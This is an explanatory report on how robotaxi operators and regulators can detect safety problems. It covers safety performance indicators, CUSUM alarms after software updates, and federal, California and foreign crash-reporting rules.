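Robotaxis that move after a collision deserve more attention than they usually get. *Crash Course for Robotaxis* (Bauranov, 2026) describes a Waymo car that hit a metal barrier eight months after the Cruise crash. The car tried to pull over with the barrier hooked onto it, and scraped five parked vehicles before it stopped. In NHTSA's database, Bauranov also found reports of robotaxis that kept moving after hitting cyclists, pedestrians and pets. These events differ greatly in severity, so a list sorted by injury would scatter them, but a count of cars that move after a collision would include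 them all, even when nobody was hurt.

### Safety performance indicators

A measure is more useful when the operator decides in advance what value would be unacceptable. UL 4600 uses safety performance indicators for this. *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)* (Koopman and Kane, 2021) requires each indicator to have a threshold tied to a claim in the safety case. If the measured value crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to correct the safety case, even if no crash has occurred.

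They give the example of a camera that misses 1 percent of objects. Whether this is acceptable depends on the other sensors. If lidar also misses 1 percent and the two fail independently, both will miss the same object about once in 10,000 times. If both fail in heavy rain, joint failures will be much more common. The threshold for the camera therefore has to be based on a claim about the whole system. Smooth cornering, by contrast, is normally only a performance indicator, because it affects passengers' comfort but may have little to do with safety.

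For school buses, the claim might be that a stopped car waits until the bus's stop arm folds away. The indicator would be the number of early departures per 10,000 stops, and the developer would set a threshold before launch. The August 2025 update would have made this claim false long before a car hit a child.

One incident is enough to disprove a claim that allows no failures, such as the claim that a car will never drive on with a person underneath it. Other claims allow a small number of incidents, and Koopman and Kane use the example of one per 100 million kilometers. A fleet that meets this limit exactly still has a 39 percent chance of at least one incident in its first 50 million kilometers, so a single early incident would be weak evidence of a breach.

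RAND's framework covers many of the same measures but doesn't tie them to claims in a safety case. It organizes them by stage of development and by whether the driving takes place in simulation, on a closed course or on public roads. RAND also recommends investigating incidents as case studies until there is enough driving for reliable statistics. Case studies are a useful addition to a threshold because one incident can reveal a fault, even though it doesn't show how common the fault is.

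RAND favors "roadmanship", the ability to avoid creating hazards and to respond well to those that others create. An operator could measure it by defining a safe space around the car, then recording how often something enters that space, who caused it and how quickly the car restores the distance. Time to collision and hard braking don't distinguish a car that cuts in from the car that has to brake for it.

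Industry guidance has become more specific since then, but it does not set the most important thresholds. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2021) recommended measures for deciding whether to deploy a fleet and for monitoring it afterward. According to Smart Cities Dive, they include crashes, citable traffic violations, the space a car keeps around itself, its control and its reaction time. AVSC (2023) then suggested setting thresholds by comparison with human driving. This could work for following distance, but human driving offers no obvious comparison for changes in the label a system gives an object.

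SAE International's *Dynamic Driving Task Assessment (DA) Metrics for Automated Driving Systems* (2025) defines measures in detail and cites evidence linking them to safety where such evidence exists. It doesn't recommend thresholds, so each company chooses its own. It also excludes what a car does when it can no longer continue its trip, which leaves out most failed stops.

Regulators are moving toward continuous monitoring. TRL's *In use monitoring of AVs*, written for Britain's planned system, concludes that crash statistics are not enough on their own and recommends combining leading and lagging indicators. The UN rules adopted in June 2026 require manufacturers to continuously monitor their vehicles' performance and report on it, according to UN News (2026). This monitoring should produce more data, but a company could still choose a lenient threshold. Publishing the threshold before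 launch would make a lenient choice easier to spot.

### Detecting a rise after an update

Suppose an operator normally expects 0.5 events of a certain kind per week. If the events are independent, their number follows a Poisson distribution, and the chance of exactly k events in a week is:

P(k) = e^(−0.5) × 0.5^k ÷ k!

This gives a 60.7 percent chance of no events, 30.3 percent of one and 7.6 percent of two. Three or more occur by chance in only 1.4 percent of weeks. But an operator that sets its alarm at three events and tracks 100 such measures will get about 1.4 false alarms a week, or 75 a year, and its staff may stop taking them seriously.

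Raising the threshold to four events reduces false alarms to about one every six weeks, but it also slows detection. If an update triples the true rate to 1.5 events a week, the operator will wait 15 weeks on average for an alarm.

A sequential test does better because it adds up evidence from several weeks. One widely used version is CUSUM, short for "cumulative sum". The operator keeps a running score, which starts at zero and can't go below it:

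new score = old score + this week's events − 1

The number subtracted lies between the normal rate of 0.5 and the rate of 1.5 that the operator wants to detect. The score keeps falling back to zero at the normal rate but tends to rise by about half a point a week at the higher rate. In this example, the alarm goes off when the score reaches 4.

| Week | Events | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 |
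| 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 |
| 6 | 3 | 4 (alarm) |

No single week had four events, so the simple rule would have missed this increase, even though there were ten events over the six weeks when the operator expected three. With 100 measures, this CUSUM also produces a false alarm about once every six weeks, but it detects a tripled rate after about eight weeks on average instead of 15.

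Eight weeks is still a long time if the fault is dangerous. A gradual rollout allows a faster comparison, because the old and new releases drive at the same time. If two equally good releases each cover half the fleet's driving, the probability that at least nine of ten events involve the new one is about 1 percent. This comparison also works when the operator doesn't know the normal event rate, provided that both releases drive in similar places at similar times.

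These calculations assume the events are independent, but one confusing closure can mislead several cars, as may have happened with Waymo's entries into freeway work zones. The operator could count each closure once when looking for a long-term trend, and set a separate alarm for when several cars make the same mistake within an hour.

The operator also has to account for how often the situation arises. Suppose a fleet encounters 2,000 stopped school buses a week and illegally passes one in 4,000, or an average of 0.5 a week. If the fleet expands into suburbs and encounters 6,000 a week, it will illegally pass an average of 1.5 a week at the same rate per encounter. The rate per mile may triple even though the software hasn't changed. To avoid a false alarm, the operator should scale the number it subtracts in the CUSUM with the number of encounters.

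This problem arose in Austin, where the school year began one day before Waymo issued the faulty release. Violations per mile could have risen from zero just because school buses were back on the road. Counting violations per encounter with a school bus would have distinguished that seasonal change from the rise that Waymo's engineers began analyzing in October.

Counting violations per encounter can miss events in which the software doesn't recognize a school bus, because those events may be left out of both the violation count and the encounter count. The operator can estimate how often this happens by having people review a random sample of video.

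### Response rules set in advance

If an operator waits for an alarm before deciding how to respond, its staff may spend days arguing over whether the problem is serious while the cars keep driving. The operator can avoid much of this delay by setting rules beforehand. The triggers in the table are invented examples.

| Response | Trigger | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Investigate | A CUSUM score reaches its limit | Review every event within two days |
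| Restrict | The events share a place or condition | Keep cars away from it |
| Roll back | The new release performs clearly worse than the old one | Return to the previous release |
| Stop | An event could have killed someone, and no narrower limit would reliably prevent another | End driverless service until there is a fix |

How much evidence an operator needs before acting should depend on the possible harm. The operator can wait for more data on a small increase in slow pickups, but shouldn't wait until cars have entered deep water three times in a week.

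Rolling back an update is often faster than writing and testing a fix, but it brings back any faults the update had corrected. The operator also has to keep the old release compatible with its current maps and hardware. Stopping the fleet also requires a plan, because ordering every car to halt where it is would block the roads. The cars should finish or safely end their trips and return to a depot.

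Regulators can use similar rules. In September 2025, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's board approved the *Resolution Approving the Conceptual Safety-Focused Autonomous Vehicle Permitting Framework* (2025), on which Koopman and Missy Cummings advised. Under the proposal, a company would have to meet stricter limits at each stage before it could run more cars, drive faster or enter busier areas. The table converts some of these limits into the minimum average number of miles between events.

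| Event | Driverless pilot | First commercial stage | Second commercial stage | Third commercial stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unplanned stop over 2 minutes | 200 | 600 | 4,000 | 8,000 |
| Unplanned stop over 15 minutes | 2,000 | 5,900 | 40,000 | 77,000 |
| Staff or tow truck must retrieve the car | 14,000 | 33,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |
| Car obstructs first responders | 14,000 | 33,000 | 250,000 | 500,000 |

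A company that exceeded a limit could be given provisional status, be returned to an earlier stage or lose its permit. The regulator would consider the circumstances and have to explain its decision, even if it decided to do nothing. The authority calls the numbers placeholders. It tested the framework on simulated data because companies' public reports lacked the necessary detail. It can't impose the rules itself because the state issues the permits.

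The limits would need to apply over short periods as well as long ones. At one stop of over two minutes per 8,000 miles, a fleet driving 6 million miles a week could have about 39,000 such stops a year. The roughly 1,600 stops during the San Francisco blackout would hardly affect that total. A limit per city per hour would have revealed the problem that evening.

### How a measure can improve while safety does not

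If a company rewards staff for improving a measure, they may improve it without making the cars safer. RAND warns that safety drivers may avoid taking over if the company wants fewer interventions. If the company instead counts only interventions that a simulation later shows were necessary, drivers may take over too readily, so the number of interventions depends partly on the rules for counting them.

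Koopman similarly argues in *Blame-Free Robotaxi Crashes Are Still Crashes* that if a company's main safety figure leaves out crashes that others caused, its engineers have less incentive to avoid them. "You get what you measure", he writes. A company may well work to prevent those crashes anyway, but he doubts that every competitor would.

Changing a definition can have the same effect. Suppose a fleet records 300 encounters a week with a time to collision below 1.5 seconds, of which 90 are below 1 second. The operator may have a good reason to lower its near-miss threshold from 1.5 seconds to 1 second, but doing so would cut the reported number by 70 percent without making the driving any safer.

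Some changes are harder to notice. A blocked car that creeps forward every 110 seconds never counts as stopped for two minutes. An update that makes tracking smoother can remove false near misses, which improves the measure even if the car drives no better. If the operator starts allowing its cars to drive in heavy rain, the same trip through a storm no longer counts as leaving the operational design domain.

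Operators can guard against this by keeping the old definition alongside the new one for several months, or by recalculating past results from stored data. They can also pair measures so that a shortcut that improves one would worsen the other. Suppressing hard braking, for example, should produce more encounters with a very low time to collision. Reviewers who don't report to the team responsible for a target should check a random sample of trips, including some in which the software recorded nothing unusual.

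## Warnings from outside the company

The companies hold most of the data that could give an early warning. Regulators, cities and the public have to rely on crash reports, complaints, tickets, videos and insurance claims. These records arrive later and are less complete, but some of them don't depend on a company noticing or admitting a problem.

### Federal crash reports

Since 2021, NHTSA has required certain companies to report crashes under its Standing General Order, which now names 106 manufacturers and operators. A crash can be reportable if the automation was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025. The table gives its thresholds and deadlines.

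| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to a hospital for treatment | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| An airbag deploys | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle needs towing | 5 days | No report |
| Damage probably exceeds $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated vehicle hit something or crashed alone | 15th of the next month | No report |
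| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated one | No report | No report |

The deadline runs from when the company receives notice of the crash from any source, including a news story or an unverified allegation. Failing to report can cost up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

Before the 2025 amendment, companies had one day to report a crash that killed someone, sent someone to a hospital or involved a pedestrian or cyclist, and had to send an update within ten days. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that the one-day rule kept company staff on call through weekends, while the agency often took several days to follow up. The longer deadline probably does little harm. Cruise met both of the old deadlines in 2023 but didn't disclose in either report that its car had dragged a pedestrian.

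More importantly, the amendment also narrowed what companies must report. They previously had to report every crash involving an automated driving system, and driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle needed towing. Now, if a driverless car stops abruptly and the car behind bumps it gently, NHTSA may never hear about it. The agency found that such "fender bender" reports rarely helped its investigations, though it accepts that automation can contribute to a crash while the car is stationary. Rear-end collisions are a weak point even for Waymo, so it would have been useful to know if minor ones were increasing. The change also makes trends harder to interpret, because a fall in reports after June 2025 may reflect only the new rules.

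In May 2026, NHTSA decided to keep the order in its current form, according to its *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026). The order expires in April 2028, but the agency plans to turn it into a regulation. It rejected a proposal to make companies report near misses, citing the burden. The order therefore doesn't require a report when a car passes a stopped school bus or enters a closed freeway lane without hitting anything. Waymo issued recalls for both problems, which the order was not designed to reveal.

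Companies may ask NHTSA to keep three fields confidential: the software version, whether the vehicle was inside its operational design domain, and the narrative of the crash. They are supposed to mark only the passages of the narrative that need protection. These fields are among the most useful for spotting a defect. Without the version, outsiders can't tell whether crashes increased after an update. Hill and Parkinson reported that "Autopilot or FSD" had been on in three fatal Tesla crashes, and redactions may explain why they could not say which system it was.

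### Why the counts cannot rank companies

The order does not require companies to report how many vehicles they have or how far those vehicles drive. A company with 50 crashes in 50 million miles has ten times as many crashes as one with 5 crashes in 500,000 miles, but a tenth of the crash rate. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) lists 1,352 reported crashes in California and 237 in Texas, a difference that mainly reflects where companies have been driving.

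The companies also differ in how many of their crashes they know about. A driverless fleet usually records its crashes in detail, but the maker of a privately owned car may hear about one only if the owner calls. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes. One receives an automatic signal whenever an airbag deploys and learns of 95, while the other relies on customers and learns of 20. The company with better monitoring would then appear almost five times as dangerous.

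Ford learned of a fatal crash in San Antonio from a social media post two weeks later, and of another in Philadelphia when NTSB investigators called a month later, according to Consumer Reports (2026). Both crashes involved BlueCruise, Ford's driver-assistance system. Ford collected data from its cars to evaluate the system, but the NTSB found that the data did not include direct signs of a crash, such as airbag deployment. The NTSB (2026) has asked NHTSA to require new cars with this kind of driver assistance to notify their manufacturer of any reportable crash.

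The NTSB had also recommended in 2017 that companies report the miles driven with automation on. It closed that recommendation in March 2026, rating NHTSA's action unacceptable. NHTSA says its order is an early-warning mechanism, not a program for "apples-to-apples" comparisons, and that it can request mileage during an investigation. Requesting mileage this way works when a single crash looks unusual enough to investigate, but it works less well for a gradual rise in common crashes, because the agency can't tell whether the rate has risen without already having the mileage.

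### Complaints, videos and city records

Anyone can file a complaint with NHTSA, including passengers and bystanders. They can do so before there has been a crash, so complaints can arrive earlier than crash reports. Several complaints about the same place can reveal a recurring fault, as at the intersection in Joppa, Maryland. But people may misremember what happened or not know whether the automation was on. A video is better evidence of what the car did, though not of what its software perceived or how often the mistake happens.

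Even so, one recorded event can be enough for a regulator to act. NHTSA opened its investigation of Waymo and school buses based on a single media report from Atlanta. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA reasoned that similar incidents had likely happened before. This was good reasoning, because a camera is unlikely to catch the only time something happens. Austin's bus cameras had recorded other incidents, though such cameras can reveal only one kind of mistake.

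Cities have records of cars that block streets. In January 2023, San Francisco's county transportation authority cited a series of 911 calls about stopped or erratic driverless cars. It warned that the calls probably covered a fraction of the stops, because most came late at night, when few people were around, and many witnesses wouldn't think to call 911. Transit logs and fire dispatch records are more systematic and can show how long a bus or an ambulance waited.

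Federal action on this problem came much later, in July 2026, when NHTSA's head said there was a "clear pattern" of self-driving cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). The agency gave developers until the end of the month to present solutions (Popa, *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference*, 2026). Federal crash reports would not have shown the pattern, because no collision occurs when an ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi.

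Insurers see minor damage that the police and NHTSA might not record. But claims can arrive late, and an insurer needs the company's mileage to calculate claims per mile. Manufacturers already report claims and notices about deaths, injuries and property damage to NHTSA. These averaged about 18,000 a year from 2018 to 2022, according to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), a carmakers' trade group. The reports are quarterly and don't identify which vehicles had automation, so they are a poor way to find a software fault quickly.

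### California's replacement for disengagement reports

For years, the best-known public data on driverless cars came from California's disengagement reports. Companies testing there had to report each year how far their cars drove and how often the automation switched off because of a failure or because safety required someone to take over. News stories often ranked companies by miles between disengagements.

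The ranking by miles between takeovers meant little because it didn't account for where companies tested or how cautious their safety drivers were. Suppose one company tests downtown with cautious drivers who take over every 1,000 miles, while another tests on quiet streets and needs a takeover every 20,000. The second appears 20 times better, though its software may be worse. The California DMV also wrote in its *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* that it wanted to avoid overreporting of "routine, non-safety deactivations".

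The reports also left out the driving that mattered most to the public. The California DMV's *Autonomous vehicle permit holders in California* notes that companies did not have to report disengagements under a deployment permit, which covers commercial service. Together, companies drove about 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025. Waymo alone drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, according to the California State Assembly paper.

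Under rules that took effect on April 28, 2026, companies now send the DMV monthly and quarterly reports (California DMV, *AV Reporting Requirements*, 2026). The table describes the main reports.

| Report | What counts | Permits covered |
|---|---|---|
| Immobilization | A driverless car stops in a traffic lane and a person has to retrieve it or drive it, on site or remotely | Testing and deployment |
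| Hard braking | Braking above 5 m/s² for at least half a second that cuts speed by at least 3 m/s, where the limit is 35 mph or more | Testing only |
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction keeps the system from driving reliably | Testing and deployment |
| Distance | Total miles driven | Testing and deployment |

Companies must also send the DMV their crash reports in the federal format, and would have to keep doing so even if NHTSA ended its order. The immobilization reports include how long the car was stopped, whether it blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same company stopped at the same time. According to the Assembly paper, the DMV previously learned of such stops only through social media and the news.

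These measures are much better than disengagements, but their definitions still exclude many incidents. Only about 64 of Waymo's 1,593 stops in the San Francisco blackout would count as immobilizations, because in the other cases the car eventually drove on by itself. The hard-braking reports also would not have included the Waymo car that struck a child in Santa Monica, because the speed limit there was 25 mph.

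Since July 1, 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer of a driverless car. A traffic ticket normally goes to the driver, so officers previously had nobody to cite when the car was empty. California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026) describes the procedure. The officer either leaves the notice with the car's registration papers, and may tell the remote operator about it, or gives it to a company representative at the scene. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer has marked the driving as dangerous. A company that fails to do so can lose its permit.

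The notice records an officer's allegation, so it doesn't prove a violation, and officers will miss most of what the cars do. But it lets the DMV hear about dangerous driving within days, without waiting for a crash, and ask for the car's video and data. Under the old rules, the DMV could only suspend or revoke a permit, but now it can also limit a company's fleet size, or the hours, weather or roads its cars drive in. Its November order keeping Waymo's driverless cars off freeways was one such restriction.

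### From an investigation to a recall query

NHTSA investigates defects in several stages, and news reports often describe an early stage as if it were a final finding. The table shows what each stage establishes.

| Stage | What it establishes | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Preliminary evaluation | NHTSA has enough reason to ask the company questions | Whether there is a defect, and how common the problem is |
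| Engineering analysis | The agency thinks the evidence justifies a deeper technical study | Whether it will seek a recall |
| Recall | The company or NHTSA has determined that a safety defect exists | Whether the remedy works |
| Recall query | NHTSA has reason to check the remedy | Whether the remedy failed, or a different fault causes similar events |

A case can skip the engineering analysis, as when Waymo filed its school bus recall 54 days after the preliminary evaluation began. Tesla's poor-visibility case took 17 months to move from preliminary evaluation to engineering analysis. The speed depends partly on whether the company agrees that it has a problem, so a quick recall may reflect cooperation more than the severity of the defect.

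Avride, another robotaxi developer, shows how the process can work for a small fleet. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*, NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on May 6, 2026, after identifying 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin, all with a safety monitor in the driver's seat. The cars had changed lanes into other vehicles and failed to slow for stopped ones. Avride replied that incidents had steadily declined relative to its mileage. That may have been true, but a falling incident rate doesn't rule out a defect, and in August Avride recalled 223 vehicles because the software could change lanes without yielding.

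Closing an investigation does not clear the product either, as the recall query into Waymo's school bus fix shows.

### Reporting duties in other countries

Where a government approves vehicles before sale, the manufacturer usually has to report problems to the approving authority. UN Regulation 171, which covers driver assistance, requires manufacturers to do this "as soon as practical" after learning of a safety-critical occurrence, as quoted by the Alliance for Automotive Innovation. The requirement applies only if the system was on in the five seconds before the occurrence, compared with 30 seconds in the US. The newer UN rules on automated driving add continuous monitoring.

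The European Union's 2022 regulation on fully automated vehicles requires manufacturers to report within a month any occurrence that needs a remedy, and to send regular reports on how the vehicles perform in service. Regular reports can reveal a trend that no single event would. The main weakness of the American system is that it can miss such trends.

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 leaves detailed reporting duties to later regulations, but makes it a crime for a company to withhold or falsify certain safety information. It also creates inspectors who investigate incidents to learn from them, without assigning blame, and requires the government to publish an annual assessment of how automated vehicles perform, a regular official account that the US lacks.

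China's national rules for road tests, issued in 2021, require companies to notify local and provincial authorities within 24 hours of a crash that causes death or serious injury. This deadline is shorter than the US one, but the public may not learn what companies report. After the Wuhan stoppage, for example, the police gave only a vague cause.

### The dispute over disclosure

Carmakers object most strongly to the US order's coverage of driver assistance, which was available in roughly half of new vehicles by the 2025 model year. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation points out that a company must review every crash it hears about to decide whether the order covers it, and many turn out not to be covered. The Alliance wants NHTSA to drop driver assistance from the order, exempt minor damage and shorten the window from 30 seconds to five.

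NHTSA estimates that reporting takes companies a total of 19,208 hours a year, at a cost of about $2.4 million. This estimate assumes two hours per report and probably leaves out much of the screening that carmakers describe. But even ten times that cost would average about $230,000 per company, which is small compared with the cost of developing these systems. Dropping driver assistance from the reporting rule would also eliminate reports that NHTSA says have informed many investigations.

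The Alliance is right that crash counts without mileage are easy to misuse, but its proposed changes don't include reporting mileage. Driverless-car operators already count their miles, and California now collects those figures, so adding mileage to the federal reports should take little extra work, at least for those companies.

Trade secrecy justifies withholding some details more than others. A crash narrative could reveal how the software weighs sensor data, which a competitor might use, but it also describes where the vehicles were and what they did, which anyone on the street could have seen. Consumer Reports argues that the details of a crash on a public road should "rarely, if ever, be considered confidential". NHTSA replies that federal law forbids it to release protected business information, even to state governments, though it is still reviewing whether it can publish more of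 what companies have marked as confidential.

Publishing more would also let outsiders check the companies' accounts. NHTSA declined to require independent verification of crash reports because this would delay them. Instead, it compares the reports with police records, news stories and complaints. That is sensible for a first report, which needs to arrive quickly, but the comparison works better when witnesses, city officials and researchers can read the narrative and point out what is missing.
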